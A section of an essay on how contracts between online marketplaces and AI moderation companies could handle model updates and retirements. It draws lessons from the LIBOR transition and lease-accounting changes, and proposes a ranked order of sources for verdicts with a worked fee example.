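### What carries over to AI agents

If AI agents froze a standard, the marketplace would have to run the snapshot alongside its updated agent, much as a borrower keeps a second set of books. The computing costs far less than the accounting, at a few units of currency a month for text. But a frozen model can't be used without its weights and software, while an accountant can still apply the rules of 2006. Since developers often retire hosted models within two years, the loan market's practice of keeping the old rules until the parties agree to change them would need a time limit.

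The old LIBOR fallbacks also show that the options on a list shouldn't all be likely to fail for the same reason. Asking banks for quotes was a poor substitute for LIBOR, because LIBOR ended when banks stopped making the loans they would be quoting rates for. An agreement that lists three hosted models from one developer could likewise lose all of them within a few months. An open-weight model that both parties have stored would be a better second choice, with a human arbitrator after it. A temporary replacement like the synthetic rate could also work, if both owners approve it and its end date in advance.

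A shared protocol could save AI companies even more, since many agreements may name the same snapshot. Suppose 40 marketplaces each have an agreement with each of ten moderation companies. Replacing the snapshot separately in all 400 agreements would cost 144,000 in staff time, at the 360 per review assumed earlier. If each of the 50 businesses instead spent 180 reviewing one shared amendment, the total would be 9,000, plus the cost of drafting it. Each agreement with its own definition of "harmful" would still need its own test, costing about 6 in model calls.

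Other parts of the record are less encouraging for AI agents, because lenders and borrowers could read each new accounting rule before it took effect. The board published drafts of the lease standard in 2010 and 2013 and issued the final version in February 2016, almost three years before companies had to use it. AT&T could exclude the standard by name because a text described the change. No such text exists for changes in a model's concepts. A developer may announce a new version, but the announcement won't list changes such as the model now classifying hunting knives as sports equipment.

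People could also explain the difference. A borrower's accountant can show that 80 million of new "debt" consists of rent, and the lender can check each lease. Comparing two versions of a model can identify the listings on which their verdicts differ, but the explanations the models generate may not reflect what produced those verdicts.

Courts and legislatures supported the human contracts. A judge could decide what "original intent" meant, and Congress acted because the end of LIBOR threatened the financial system. The owners of AI agents can also go to court, but a legislature is unlikely to name a successor to a retired moderation model.

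The replacement for LIBOR was also unusually simple, since adding one constant to the new rate, SOFR, matched it to the old one on average. But in a banking crisis, LIBOR would have risen as banks lost trust in each other, and SOFR plus a constant would not. A change in how a model interprets "harmful" is often worse, because it can change how the listings rank against each other, and adding a constant can't then restore the old verdicts.

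### An order of precedence for the marketplace

The marketplace and the moderation company have several sources for a verdict on a listing, and these can disagree. They should agree on a ranking of the sources at signing, before either owner knows which ranking would favour it. The table gives one possible ranking. The first row that applies to a listing determines its verdict.

| Rank | What decides | Listings it covers |
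|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amendment that both owners have signed | Those the amendment names, from its start date |
| 2 | The anchor set | Those that match an agreed example |
| 3 | A human arbitrator | Kinds of listing outside the snapshot's agreed scope |
| 4 | The pinned snapshot | All other disputed listings |
| 5 | A successor model named at signing | The same, if the snapshot is missing or altered |
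| 6 | A human arbitrator | The same, if no successor passes its test |

The table omits the updated agents because they decide only undisputed listings. Each owner controls its own agent's updates, so giving either agent the final decision would let its owner rewrite the agreement. Even if both agents reject the snapshot's verdict, that shouldn't change the term, since one update to a shared model family can shift both agents' judgments. But it is a good reason for the owners to consider an amendment.

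The anchor set outranks the snapshot because the owners looked at the anchor cases and agreed on the answers, whereas they accepted the snapshot's other verdicts without seeing them. A listing should match an anchor only if it has the same kind of product and the same selling tactic. Otherwise, a party could claim that every lamp resembles an anchor. New anchors should apply only to listings posted after both owners approved them.

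The owners should also run the snapshot on all 200 anchors before signing and record any disagreements between the two. If the snapshot later gets an anchor wrong that it used to get right, and does so again on a retest, the host may have changed the snapshot.

Suppose 20 of a month's 400 disputed listings match anchors, and the owners had classed 14 of those as harmful. Another 30 contain hidden instructions to shopping agents, a practice outside the snapshot's scope, so the arbitrator rules on them as a group for a fee of 500. The snapshot classifies 260 of the remaining 350 as harmful and 60 as harmless. Its runs give conflicting results for the other 30, which count as harmless under the agreed default. The moderation company owes 13,700 for the 274 harmful listings, and another 1,500 if the arbitrator rules against it. Under the agents' own readings, it would have owed either nothing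 or 20,000.

If the snapshot is retired in month ten, disputed penalties stay on hold until the successor passes a test on the anchors, including some its developer has never seen.
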